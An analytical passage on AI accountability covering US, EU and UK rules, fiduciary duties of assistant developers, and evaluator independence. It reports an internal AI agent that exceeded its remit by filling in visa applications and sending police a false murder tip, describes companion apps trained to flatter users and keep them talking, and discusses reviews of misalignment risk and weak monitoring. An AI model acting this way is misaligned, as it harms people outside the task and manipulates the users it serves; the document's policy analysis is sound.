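Computing power and revenue are convenient thresholds because a company can work out whether it has crossed them, but they are imperfect measures of danger. A start-up with a dangerous model and little revenue would not need a framework in California, and a developer that trains an equally capable model with a tenth of the computing power might not be a frontier developer. California's law also has no equivalent of Article 25. A firm that buys access to a frontier model and retrains it to remove its safeguards does not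 become a frontier developer, because it has not used enough computing power itself.

The incident rules have a similar weakness, because California's SB 53 counts its 15-day reporting deadline from the day a company discovers an incident. A company that rarely reads its logs can therefore report very late and still meet the deadline. A case that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 shows how late discovery can be. One of its internal AI agents had tried to fill in American visa applications and had sent police in Philadelphia a false tip about a murder. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction*, reports that the company told the governments concerned only months later, apparently because it had only recently found the incidents in its logs. SB 53 probably did not cover them, since Anthropic described the agent as a non-frontier one and it injured nobody.

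### Information and control

*Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain*, by the software trade association BSA, recommends that laws assign each duty to the company with the information and control needed to perform it. It distinguishes developers from deployers and from integrators, which build other companies' models into their products. For example, a bank that deploys a model can see its customers' complaints but not the training data, and the developer often doesn't know how the bank uses the model. Privacy laws similarly separate companies that decide why to process personal data from those that process it on their instructions.

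This is a good argument, and it resembles Moreau's about the officer and her soldiers. It also serves BSA's members, because a company that sells software to other businesses has less work and lower costs if its duties don't extend to how its customers use the software.

Basing duties on what a company knows has a weakness, because companies partly choose what they know. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can study how customers use it, or require them by contract to report problems. If its duties covered only what it already knew, it could reduce them by not looking. A better rule would assign a duty to whoever could obtain the information and act on it at reasonable cost. The AI Act partly does this by requiring providers to monitor high-risk systems after sale and deployers to report what they see.

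Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) identifies a gap in the rules for general-purpose models. If a firm modifies a model too little to become the provider of a new one, neither the Act nor the Commission's guidelines specify who must ensure the changes comply. The original provider may not know about the changes, and the firm that made them is not the model's provider, so perhaps nobody will update the model's documentation.

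The hiring tool could fail in a similar way. Suppose the software firm tests it thoroughly on applicants for a wide range of jobs, and the employer then uses it to hire warehouse workers in a town where many people have had long spells out of work. The tool marks these applicants down. The firm has tested the tool for its advertised purpose, and the employer has followed the instructions. The employer must monitor the tool "on the basis of the instructions for use", so if these don't mention gaps in employment, it may never check how the tool treats them. Each company could plausibly claim to have done its part, even if qualified people were turned down.

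One remedy is to place the same duty on two companies. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a US federal court considered a claim that Workday's hiring software discriminated against a man who had applied for more than a hundred jobs. Workday argued that it was not the employer. The court allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated the job of rejecting candidates to its software. On that theory, a software company can share a duty with its customers because of what its product does, regardless of what their contracts call the company.

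Britain has no general AI statute to assign duties to developers and deployers. In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), which lists uncertain legal liability among the problems with existing protections. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the committee's recommendations would put duties of due diligence on developers as well as deployers.

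Two months later the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety. They include inadequate liability and redress, the lack of any power to halt a deployment, and too little control over models that developers use internally before release. The government's AI Security Institute tests models, but it is not a regulator and depends on developers' voluntary cooperation. The committee wants the government to consider a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, alongside narrower rules, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international agreement.

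A general duty to prevent harm would cover cases missing from any list of tasks, including some that no role now covers. British workplace law already has such a duty. Since 1974 employers have had to protect their workers' health and safety "so far as is reasonably practicable", and in a prosecution the employer must prove that it could not reasonably have done more. Courts and official codes have gradually made the phrase's meaning clearer. An AI developer would have much less guidance at first. The committee's list of gaps begins with Britain's failure to define which harms and levels of risk are acceptable. The committee also notes that American and Chinese firms outside Britain's jurisdiction build most of the advanced models.

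Kahn compares strict liability to the rule that a tiger's owner is responsible for anyone it hurts, even if the owner took precautions. An injured person would not have to show which test the developer should have run, and the developer would have a reason to look for dangers that no regulator had listed. Kahn warns that strict liability might not work, could curtail open-source development, and might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. The last effect could occur because developers who must pay for their customers' mistakes may prefer to do the customers' work themselves.

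Strict liability would also help some victims more than others. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and does not require an injured person to prove negligence. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data. A patient harmed by the drug-checking tool might therefore have a claim, but an applicant unfairly denied a job would usually have to rely on discrimination law. In Britain, the Law Commission's *Product liability* consultation is open until 14 January 2027.

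### From legal duties to moral ones

California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York gives them 72 hours. A developer has a moral reason to warn people soon enough for them to protect themselves, but there doesn't seem to be a single morally correct deadline, so a legislature has to choose one within limits.

Law can make a vague moral duty definite, a function Thomas Aquinas described in the thirteenth century. Some laws, such as the ban on killing, follow directly from moral principles. Others settle what the principles leave open, much as a builder who must make a house still has to choose its shape. Once a legislature has set a reasonable reporting deadline and officials have planned around it, a developer that reports late has let them down, even if another deadline would have been just as good.

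A law can do this only if it is a reasonable attempt to specify the duty, and legislators also have other aims. They postponed the duties for hiring tools by 16 months because standards and assessors were not ready. It is fair not to fine a company for missing a conformity assessment that it could not yet obtain or carry out properly, but the tools can treat applicants just as unfairly in the meantime. An employer that uses one in 2026 should still have a competent person check its rankings, though it has to work out for itself how many. The developer of the drug-checking tool owes the hospital a warning even if the fault is far too small to count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53.

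An employer that tells applicants about the tool only to avoid a fine has still given them the information it owed. Some other duties are harder to fulfill with only that motive, because no rule can fully describe how to do them well. The employer might assign a trained manager to oversee the tool and give her 400 applications to review in an eight-hour day, which leaves 72 seconds for each. Whether or not a regulator decides that she has the "necessary support" that Article 26 requires, she can't give most applicants the fair second look that an overseer is meant to provide.

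The July amendments widened this gap in one place. Providers and deployers used to have to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they need only take measures to support that understanding. An employer might satisfy the new rule by showing its managers a short training video, but if the managers still don't know when to distrust the tool's rankings, the employer has not done what it owes the applicants.

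## Do developers owe users loyalty and care?

A trustee who manages a child's inheritance must act in the child's interest, and no rule can fully describe what that will require. Lawyers call this a fiduciary duty, which is a duty to act in another's interest, owed by someone with discretion over that person's affairs. In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026), the philosopher Benjamin Lange argues that developers of AI assistants have such duties to people who use the assistants for weeks or months. His argument is a moral one that borrows the law's categories. The law does not yet treat chatbots this way, as *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) points out.

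### From control to a fiduciary relationship

The argument starts from three facts about long-term use. The developer decides how the assistant behaves and what it remembers, which gives it discretion over things that matter greatly to users, such as their mental health, judgement, time and attention. Users are vulnerable to those decisions because, although they can change a setting or leave, they cannot inspect the training or find out whose interests it served. They also rely on the developer more over time, as they confide in the assistant, adapt it to their habits and perhaps grow fond of it.

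Lange denies that control alone makes anyone a fiduciary. An employer has discretion over its employees' income and working day, but may still run the business for its own benefit. Such power can give the employer a duty to keep its staff safe, much as Moreau's officer must protect her soldiers, without giving it a duty to put their interests first.

The missing element is an undertaking. Someone becomes a fiduciary by undertaking, openly or by implication, to act for another person, who then reasonably relies on this. Trustees do so by accepting a recognised legal position. In less familiar relationships, courts look at how the parties have behaved. Lange argues that developers give the undertaking through design, by building assistants for advice or companionship that are attentive and constant, express concern for users and invite users to depend on them. He adds that fiduciary law typically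 holds people to such undertakings even when their contracts disclaim them.

The strength of the undertaking depends on what the assistant is for, how much it invites users to disclose, and how long they are meant to use it. It is strong enough to create the duties when someone has used a general-purpose assistant for months, with custom instructions and a store of personal details, but probably not when a tool is meant for a single session. Lange applies the duties to whichever company has the relevant control, so a firm that builds a companion app on another company's model can have them too.

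The undertaking is the step most open to doubt. A friendly barman has not undertaken to put his customers' health ahead of his sales, and people who know that apps compete for their attention may be unreasonable to rely on one that says it cares. But a strict requirement that reliance be reasonable would let an industry escape its duties by becoming notorious for ignoring them. Lange can avoid this result if "reasonably" refers to what the product's own behaviour entitles people to expect. A barman who urged a lonely customer to confide in him every night for a year, and claimed to care only about the customer's good, would owe that customer more than a seller ordinarily owes a buyer.

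### The four duties

Lange takes four duties from fiduciary law and matches each to a risk that users face.

| Duty | What it requires | Risk to users | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Use control over the assistant in users' interests | Replies serve to keep them engaged | Separate the staff who answer for engagement targets from those who design training and behaviour |
| Care | Make competent, informed decisions | Harm builds up too slowly for a user to notice | Monitor users as a group for harmful patterns, with outside review |
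| Candour | Disclose the facts users need to protect themselves | The assistant expresses commitments the company will not keep, or changes without warning | Announce material changes in advance, with reasons and time to leave |
| Good faith | Use authority only for purposes that fit the relationship | The developer remakes the assistant on grounds users never authorised | Review and record the reasons for each material revision, and offer a choice of settings where possible |

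The duty of care includes a duty to look for harm to users. A user who becomes delusional over three months may see nothing odd in any one conversation, but the developer could see the pattern across many users. On Lange's account, a developer that could detect the pattern but does not look for it has breached its duty, even if it could not have prevented the harm. By contrast, California's deadline for reporting an incident starts only when the company discovers it.

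Monitoring users more closely also gives the company more power over them. Lange accepts that a developer may choose a design that limits monitoring to protect privacy, but not to remain ignorant. The two designs could be identical, so only the developer's reasons would distinguish them. He relies on documented procedures to make those reasons open to review, but a company that preferred not to know would presumably write documents that hide that motive.

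On candour, Lange cites a study by Julian De Freitas and colleagues of Replika, a companion app. After an undisclosed update changed how the companions behaved, the share of posts about mental health in a users' forum rose roughly fivefold. Forum posts are a crude measure of distress, since upset people post more, but they suggest that the change mattered greatly to some users. Candour also applies to an assistant's habits. A user warned at sign-up that the assistant tends to flatter people will forget the warning or assume that a particular compliment is sincere.

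Good faith covers a case that the other duties do not. Suppose a developer makes its assistant disagree with users more often because the developer thinks this is good for them. The developer expects to lose some business and announces the change in advance. Lange thinks the developer may still wrong users who had set up the assistant to work differently, because they never authorised it to decide what was good for them. He compares the developer to a trustee who invests competently but is driven by her own ideology. Changes are permissible if the developer's real reason is to obey the law, stop abuse or protect third parties.

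This is the most disputable of the four duties. If the old version had been flattering users into bad decisions, the duty of care would seem to require revising it, even though good faith counts against the revision. This conflict doesn't arise in Lange's example, which assumes no sign of harm. A real developer would often have some evidence of harm but not enough to be sure.

### A companion app that rewards time spent

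Suppose a company trains a companion app by scoring its replies. Clinicians rate each reply out of ten for how much it helps the user, and the company adds a bonus for every further minute the user stays. A lonely man writes that he ought to phone his sister but would rather keep talking to the app. Reply A encourages him to phone. Clinicians rate it 8, and users stay another 5 minutes on average. Reply B tells him how much the app enjoys their talks. Clinicians rate it 3, and users stay another 35 minutes on average.

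If the bonus is w points per minute, A scores 8 + 5w and B scores 3 + 35w, so B scores higher whenever w is above 1/6.

| Bonus per minute | Score of A | Score of B | Reply that training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 3 | A |
| 0.1 | 8.5 | 6.5 | A |
| 0.2 | 9 | 10 | B |

With a bonus of 0.2, the app learns to keep the man talking. With 0.1, it learns the better reply, but on Lange's view the company is still disloyal, because its own interest in the man's time helped determine the score. If the clinicians had rated the replies 8 and 6, even the smaller bonus would have favoured B.

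Companies do train for this sort of result. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), leaked documents showed that Meta was training chatbots to message users first to "improve re-engagement and user retention."

Lange sets out three ways to deal with a conflict of interest, in order of priority. A company that can eliminate the conflict must do so. The app's developer might charge a fixed fee in advance, so that it earned nothing from longer conversations, though it would still want customers to renew. A company that cannot eliminate the conflict must neutralise it, by preventing the remaining commercial interest from influencing decisions about users. The developer could set the bonus to zero, keep usage figures away from the training team and let outsiders review the scoring.

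The conflict may be hard to neutralise because the company's interest can be built into an assistant's training target, whereas a financial adviser's commission is separate from her advice. Even if training doesn't directly reward time spent with the assistant, a score based on users' ratings could reward flattery, which also keeps people talking. Lange regards relying on such ratings as a problem of competence at first, and as disloyalty once the company knows about the flaw and leaves it in place because fixing it would reduce engagement.

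If the company can neither eliminate nor neutralise the conflict, it must stop the conflicted activity. That might mean ending training on usage data rather than closing the whole app. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* also allows a conflicted agent to disclose its conflict, but Lange puts more trust in changes to how the company is organised. A lonely man using the app late at night can do little with the knowledge that it profits from his use of it.

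### Disloyalty without harm

Now suppose the man phones his sister anyway and the bonus never harms any user. Lange holds that the company has still breached its duty of loyalty. He compares the company to a trustee who invests the trust's money in a venture from which she personally profits. Even if the venture makes money for the trust, she has done wrong by making the decision when she had a personal stake in the outcome.

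English law has taken a similar view since *Keech v Sandford* in 1726. A landlord refused to renew a lease for a child, so the child's trustee took the lease for himself. The child lost nothing, since he could not have had the lease, but the court made the trustee hold it for the child and hand over the profits.

Duty and self-interest are easier to tell apart when disloyalty harms no one than in the case of the drug-checking tool. The danger to patients from the tool's hidden fault could also cost the developer money if anyone discovered it. But if the time bonus brings in three million dollars a year and injures nobody, the company faces no injury lawsuits and probably no scandal. Keeping the bonus is then in the company's interest, even though loyalty requires the company to remove it.

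Lange argues that disloyalty is wrong even when it hurts no one, because people who cannot check a fiduciary's judgement are entitled to judgement that does not serve her own interests. A less ambitious argument is that a strict rule protects users, because slow harm is hard to detect and people with something to gain judge themselves leniently. The duty would then rest on the risk to users, which is still a moral reason rather than a prudential one. The remedy in *Keech* would also bring a company's self-interest closer to its duty, since a company that had to hand over the three million would gain nothing from disloyalty that was discovered.

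### Duties to users and duties to shareholders

The American law professor Jack Balkin proposed a broader version of the idea on his blog, Balkinization (2014). He argued that an online company that is an "information fiduciary" must not use its customers' personal information against their interests, even if it has never promised not to.

In the best-known reply, *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, the legal scholars Khan and Pozen (2019) argued that Facebook's directors already have fiduciary duties to its shareholders, and that what is good for users is often bad for shareholders. They also argued that Facebook supplies a communications network rather than expert judgement, and that users can hardly have approved the arrangement when more than two-thirds do not know that the company classifies their interests. They feared that the proposal would distract lawmakers from the business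 model and market dominance of the largest companies.

Some of this applies less well to AI assistants. An assistant that discusses someone's marriage or medication gives individual advice, as a doctor does, and many users pay for the assistant themselves. Lange also limits his claim to long-term use of assistants and offers it as a complement to regulation and competition policy. The conflict with shareholders' interests remains, because a companion app's owners profit when users stay.

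Tuch (2020), in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, replies that a company's duties to users would not really conflict with its directors' duties to shareholders. Law in Delaware, where the big technology companies are incorporated, requires directors to keep the company within its legal obligations, even if breaking them would be more profitable. Directors who deliberately let the company breach a legal duty to users could be personally liable. Tuch notes that the investment bank Goldman Sachs often acts as a fiduciary for its customers while its directors have duties to its shareholders. He adds that a strong temptation to exploit people is often the reason for imposing fiduciary duties, so it cannot be a reason against them.

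This answers Khan and Pozen if a legislature or court has made the duty law, but it helps less if the duty is only moral. Directors who gave up the three million today could probably defend the decision as a business judgement, but they could not tell shareholders that the law required it.

### Can users sign the duties away?

Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel deny that fiduciary duties are a special kind of obligation. On their contractarian view, these duties are default contract terms that the parties would have agreed to if they had bargained over them. Lange does not try to refute this view. He needs only the claim that users are owed more than the terms they actually accepted.

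The two views may largely agree on what the duties require, since few people would knowingly agree to confide in an adviser trained to prolong the conversation. They disagree about whether users can waive those duties. If loyalty is a default term, a developer can offer a free companion that openly maximises the time people spend with it, and adults can accept, as they do with video games. Lange holds that small print cannot cancel what the assistant's behaviour repeatedly conveys. A contractarian could accept much of this, because a waiver that nobody has read is poor evidence of a bargain. It is harder to settle the case of a user who understands exactly what the app is doing and wants it anyway.

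### Other users, open models and people who are not users

Users' interests can conflict. Suppose the companion app starts ending conversations at midnight because late talks worsen some people's insomnia, and a nurse who works evenings loses the company she looked forward to after her shift. Lange leaves such conflicts to later work. Trust law suggests a partial answer, since a trustee with several beneficiaries must treat them even-handedly but need not give each the best possible result. Letting each user choose a cutoff would resolve this case, but individual settings would not resolve every conflict over how to train a model that everyone shares.

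His account also does not necessarily cover openly released models that people run on their own computers. The original developer cannot monitor those users or revise their copies, so it cannot apply most of the measures for care and good faith. But it did choose how to train the model, and Lange says that for hosted assistants, loyalty binds whoever sets the training objectives. That reasoning might extend to a companion model that a company trained to be addictive and then released openly. It is less clear that the company has made any commitment to strangers who download its files.

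The largest gap concerns people who are not users. In the hospital case, doctors, not patients, use the drug-checking tool, and someone attacked with a weapon that a model helped to build has no relationship with the developer. Loyalty to users could even harm such people if it meant helping users with whatever they wanted. Fiduciary law does not require this, since a lawyer may not help a client commit fraud, and Lange allows revisions that protect third parties. But a developer's duty to those third parties needs some other basis, such as the general duty not to endanger people.

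### American demands for a duty of care

Lange's argument appeared during a campaign for new chatbot laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts about 126 chatbot bills in 37 American states this year. In October the companion-chatbot company Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, after families claimed its products had contributed to teenagers' suicides. In November Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, pointed out that no federal law specifically requires companies to test chatbots for harm to children, and that companies can quietly abandon voluntary commitments. The group wants Congress to impose a duty of care on developers and deployers. They would have to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harm to minors and publish the results of safety evaluations.

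In July, Nonnecke (2026), the group's policy director, argued in *Why Congress Must Codify a Chatbot Duty of Care* that negligence law already expects companies to design products with reasonable care, but that courts act only after someone has been hurt. Character.AI's bankruptcy strengthens the point, because an insolvent company may be unable to pay what it owes. Nonnecke answers the objection that the duty would crush start-ups by arguing that what counts as reasonable care varies with a company's resources. The Senate version of the Kids Online Safety Act and a bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn both contain a duty of care.

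This duty has the same name as one of Lange's four duties but requires less. A toy manufacturer must take reasonable care not to injure children, but may otherwise design its toys to make as much money as possible. A developer could meet a similar standard and still reward its app for the time users spend on it, as long as this caused no foreseeable harm.

The Future of Life Institute's *Safe AI for Kids Act* (2026), a model state bill, goes further. It would require companies to put young users' safety ahead of engagement and revenue, and forbid them to optimise minors' chatbots for longer sessions. It would make developers liable for injuries to users even if they had taken all reasonable care and had not supplied the chatbot directly, so it might cover some openly released models. Anyone harmed by a violation could sue, whether or not they had used the chatbot.

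Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, warns against moral panic and a patchwork of state laws, and prefers transparency, targeted safeguards and better parental controls. A patchwork is a real problem, although a single federal duty would reduce it if it replaced the state rules. Parental controls are useful where parents know which chatbot a child is using, but parents can't use them to see what behavior the chatbot was rewarded for in training.

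The closest match to Lange's duty of loyalty is in a bill that North Carolina legislators introduced in 2025. Its first part, the *Chatbot Licensing Act*, deals with chatbots that handle health information. Its second part, the Chatbot Safety and Privacy Act, would require companies that offer companion chatbots to detect and prevent emotional dependence, and to put a user's psychological well-being ahead of "user engagement or retention." This part covers adults as well as children, so it would protect the man who put off phoning his sister.

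## What does an evaluator owe, and to whom?

An evaluator's report is worth reading only if its findings do not depend on what the developer of the model wants, because people read it to learn things the developer might prefer to hide. An evaluator that was loyal to the developer, as a trustee should be to the person whose affairs she manages, would therefore be useless. Greed need not stop a developer from building a good model, but an evaluator that sells favourable results is no longer doing its job. This makes evaluators the clearest test of whether role duties can hold against self-interest.

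Some arithmetic shows how quickly a report loses its value. Suppose half of all models are safe, and a careful evaluator passes 90% of the safe ones and 10% of the unsafe ones. Someone who learns that a model has passed can then be 90% confident that it is safe. Now let c be the chance that the evaluator, having decided to fail a model, gives in to the developer and passes it anyway. A pass then justifies a confidence of only

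(0.9 + 0.1c) / (1 + c)

If c is 0.1, that is 83%, and if c is 0.5, it is 63%. If the evaluator always gives in, it is 50%, the same as before anyone ran a test. Readers usually can't tell which evaluators give in, so they have to discount the honest reports too.

### What the function requires

The developer usually hires the evaluator, but the evaluator owes most of its duties to the people who rely on its report. The US Supreme Court took a similar view of auditors in *United States v. Arthur Young & Co.* (1984), contrasting a lawyer, who advises and advocates for a client, with an accountant who certifies a company's public accounts and owes "complete fidelity to the public trust." Courts have been slower to let the public sue, so an auditor can owe accuracy to people who have no legal claim against her. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court held that a lender who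 had relied on a careless audit could not sue the auditors for negligence, partly because an unlimited number of strangers might rely on the same audit.

Independence is the most obvious of these duties. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out the usual conditions, which are that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. An evaluator that takes no money can still lose access, because it needs the developer's permission to examine unreleased models and internal records. Like the Chalk River regulator, it must also keep other people's wishes out of its verdict, including those of hospitals that badly want the tool.

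Readers depend on the evaluator's competence as well. If the evaluator prompts a model clumsily, the model may fail at a dangerous task that a skilled criminal could get it to perform, and the report will be wrong even if everyone was honest. Since even a good test covers only part of what a model can do, the evaluator has to disclose how much it saw, how long it had, who paid, and what the developer removed from the report. According to the Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, evaluators should also explain why they developed a test and which contexts the results apply to.

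The developer can expect the evaluator to keep its trade secrets, and the public benefits from some secrecy too. The Canadian institute favours maximum transparency, but Britain's AI Security Institute, AISI, notes that it would still withhold weapons-related data and ways around a model's safeguards. Keeping secrets also requires work on security. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models in March and had tried in May to reach internal data through an endpoint it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive either time, but it spent more on security afterwards.

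An evaluator's duty of confidentiality has limits. The evaluator in the hospital case has a contract to test for other hazards and noticed the drug-checking fault by chance. It should tell the developer at once and press it to warn the hospital. If the developer refuses, the evaluator should warn the hospital itself, much as American lawyers may reveal a client's confidence to prevent a death. It could avoid most of this conflict by refusing to sign any contract that doesn't allow such warnings.

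The evaluator also owes the developer a fair hearing, because an evaluator can misread a log, and a mistaken finding can drive away the developer's customers. The developer should have a chance to correct factual errors before publication, but no say over the conclusions. Finally, the evaluator must take care not to harm outsiders, who may never have heard of the test.

### Four attempts to write the duties down

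AI evaluators have no licensing body, and until Illinois's audit requirement begins in 2028, American developers can mostly choose whether to give evaluators access. "There's no one forcing them to work with third-party experts," Miles Brundage told Fortune (2026). Brundage worked at OpenAI for seven years and then founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that aims to make outside audits normal.

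The most detailed proposal, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), appeared with AVERI's launch in January 2026. It defines four assurance levels, based on how much confidence an audit supports. Level 1 matches the best current practice, in which the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At level 2, the auditor sees more private information, relies less on the company's statements and examines the whole organisation as well as the model. At level 4, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a starting point for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leaders, but do not think levels 3 and 4 are feasible yet.

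Brundage and colleagues borrow their rules on independence from financial auditing. Auditors would have to disclose financial relationships and observe a cooling-off period when moving between audit work and the industry, in either direction. Standard terms would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. They also call for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the audited company, and for a body that would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

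The Decoder reports that AVERI's funders include the AI Underwriting Company and employees of leading AI companies. Two of the paper's authors work at the AI Underwriting Company. An insurer gains from better audits of every developer, so this tie is less worrying than a fee from the company being audited, but readers should still know about it.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of large AI developers, had described its members' practice the previous August. An outside assessor can confirm a developer's work by repeating its tests or checking its reasoning, test the model by different methods, or supply expertise that the developer lacks. The Forum acknowledges that each approach has weaknesses. For example, repeating a test may require a nearly identical version of the model and full records of the original procedure, which are often hard to get. The Forum lists independent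 judgment as a feature of a good assessment, but it leaves developers to engage assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals", so a developer can avoid learning something unwelcome by choosing a shallow assessment.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, issued a best-practice document in July 2026 that is mainly about competence. It covers automated tests, in which software grades a model's answers. The network advises evaluators to define what they are measuring, keep full logs, read transcripts for signs of cheating and report their uncertainty. They should also find the best prompts with some of their questions, say 75 out of a hundred, and report results only for the rest, so that they don't tune the prompts to the questions they report on. Where a test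 doesn't need internet access, they should turn it off so that models can't look up the answers.

Evaluators have written their own standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency when an outside body tests a model. The AI Evaluator Forum issued it, and the speakers at the forum's launch came from METR, AVERI, RAND and other evaluation groups.

| Author | Whom the author represents | Main subject | What it leaves open |
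|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues | AVERI, universities, evaluators and others | Independence, access and levels of assurance | What should replace payment by the audited company |
| Frontier Model Forum | Developers | Ways to check a developer's safety tests | When a developer must admit an assessor, and how much it must show |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Governments | How to run and record automated tests | Independence, payment, and how to interpret results |
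| AI Evaluator Forum | Evaluators | Minimum terms for an independent evaluation | How to make developers accept the terms |

Some of the gaps are explained by who wrote each document. Developers kept control over when outsiders test their models, and evaluators asked for the access they need. The evaluators' demands aren't wrong just because they serve evaluators, since readers of their reports would also want them to have that access. But all four documents are voluntary, and an evaluator that insists on good terms can lose the work to one that doesn't.

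### The auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on how such pressure affects auditors' honesty comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many polluting plants had to choose and pay their own private auditors, who measured emissions and reported to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants over two years, and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

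The researchers left about half the plants under the old system. For the rest, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent technicians to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also linked the auditors' pay to their accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates in their smoke, but the independent measurements put the true share at 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants then cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

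Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully at plants under the new one, so the difference is hard to attribute to the experiment recruiting better people. The firms had the same duty to tell the truth at every plant, but it had little visible effect at plants under the old system. A regulator that relied on that duty alone would have believed the 7% figure.

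The auditors still had a duty to report honestly, which is why their false reports were morally wrong as well as inaccurate. Duflo and colleagues did not test whether a stronger professional culture could have kept the auditors honest without new incentives. They also introduced several changes together, so we can't tell from the main comparison how much each contributed.

AI evaluation resembles the old Gujarat system in some ways. The developer chooses the evaluator, negotiates the terms and need not invite it back. A proposal in Tech Policy Press would have developers pay into a common assessment fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help set up. A developer could then no longer punish an evaluator by withholding its fee, but evaluators would still depend on the industry for money, partly through the industry's own association. A fund controlled by a regulator or independent board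 would be closer to the Gujarat reform.

The other changes are harder to copy. Random assignment requires a pool of auditors who can do the same job, and few organisations can test the most advanced models. Repeating a measurement is straightforward with a probe in a chimney and fairly easy with a benchmark. But Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Two honest evaluators could therefore see the same evidence and disagree. Gujarat's regulator could also order a plant to close, whereas in most places a developer with a bad evaluation faces only the reaction of its customers and the press.

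### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR took no payment from Anthropic for its largest review, so the Gujarat payment reform would have made little difference there. But METR still depends on Anthropic for access, and the company has had varying powers over what METR could publish.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence in Anthropic's February report inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey and counted one missing answer as a no. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, and based its agreement on other evidence, including its own tests of the model. When Anthropic planned corrections to its report, METR published an updated review beside the original and advised readers to use the original. This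 gave Anthropic a fair hearing and let readers see what had changed.

The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), had a narrower basis, because the reviewers used only the internal version of Anthropic's August report. They called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

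Anthropic could have redacted any part of this review or vetoed its publication. It did neither, and METR changed only minor points after hearing the company's comments. The veto still matters, because a favourable review is weaker evidence if an unfavourable one might never have been published. The published review did include criticism, which reduces this concern.

METR had much deeper access for its November work. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They conducted about fifteen interviews and examined data on computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic let them use its models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

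METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's own capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the speed-up. Readers who saw only the headline figure would not know how much it depended on judgement.

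METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins by disclosing that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." That is a commercial reason, and also a moral one if faster rivals are dangerous, but readers can't tell which weighed more. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published earlier that year, METR had been able to assure readers that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions about four developers, apart from exceptions it noted.

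Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, argues that outsiders may have to trust an evaluator not to lie, but should not have to trust its judgement on hard scientific questions. Outsiders should see enough evidence to form their own view, which would also make it harder for companies to get away with hiring overly friendly evaluators. The November assessment could not meet that standard. Brundage and colleagues suggest a partial remedy, in which the auditor would give the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. A second evaluator with the same access could also check the first one's judgements, as the technicians did in Gujarat.

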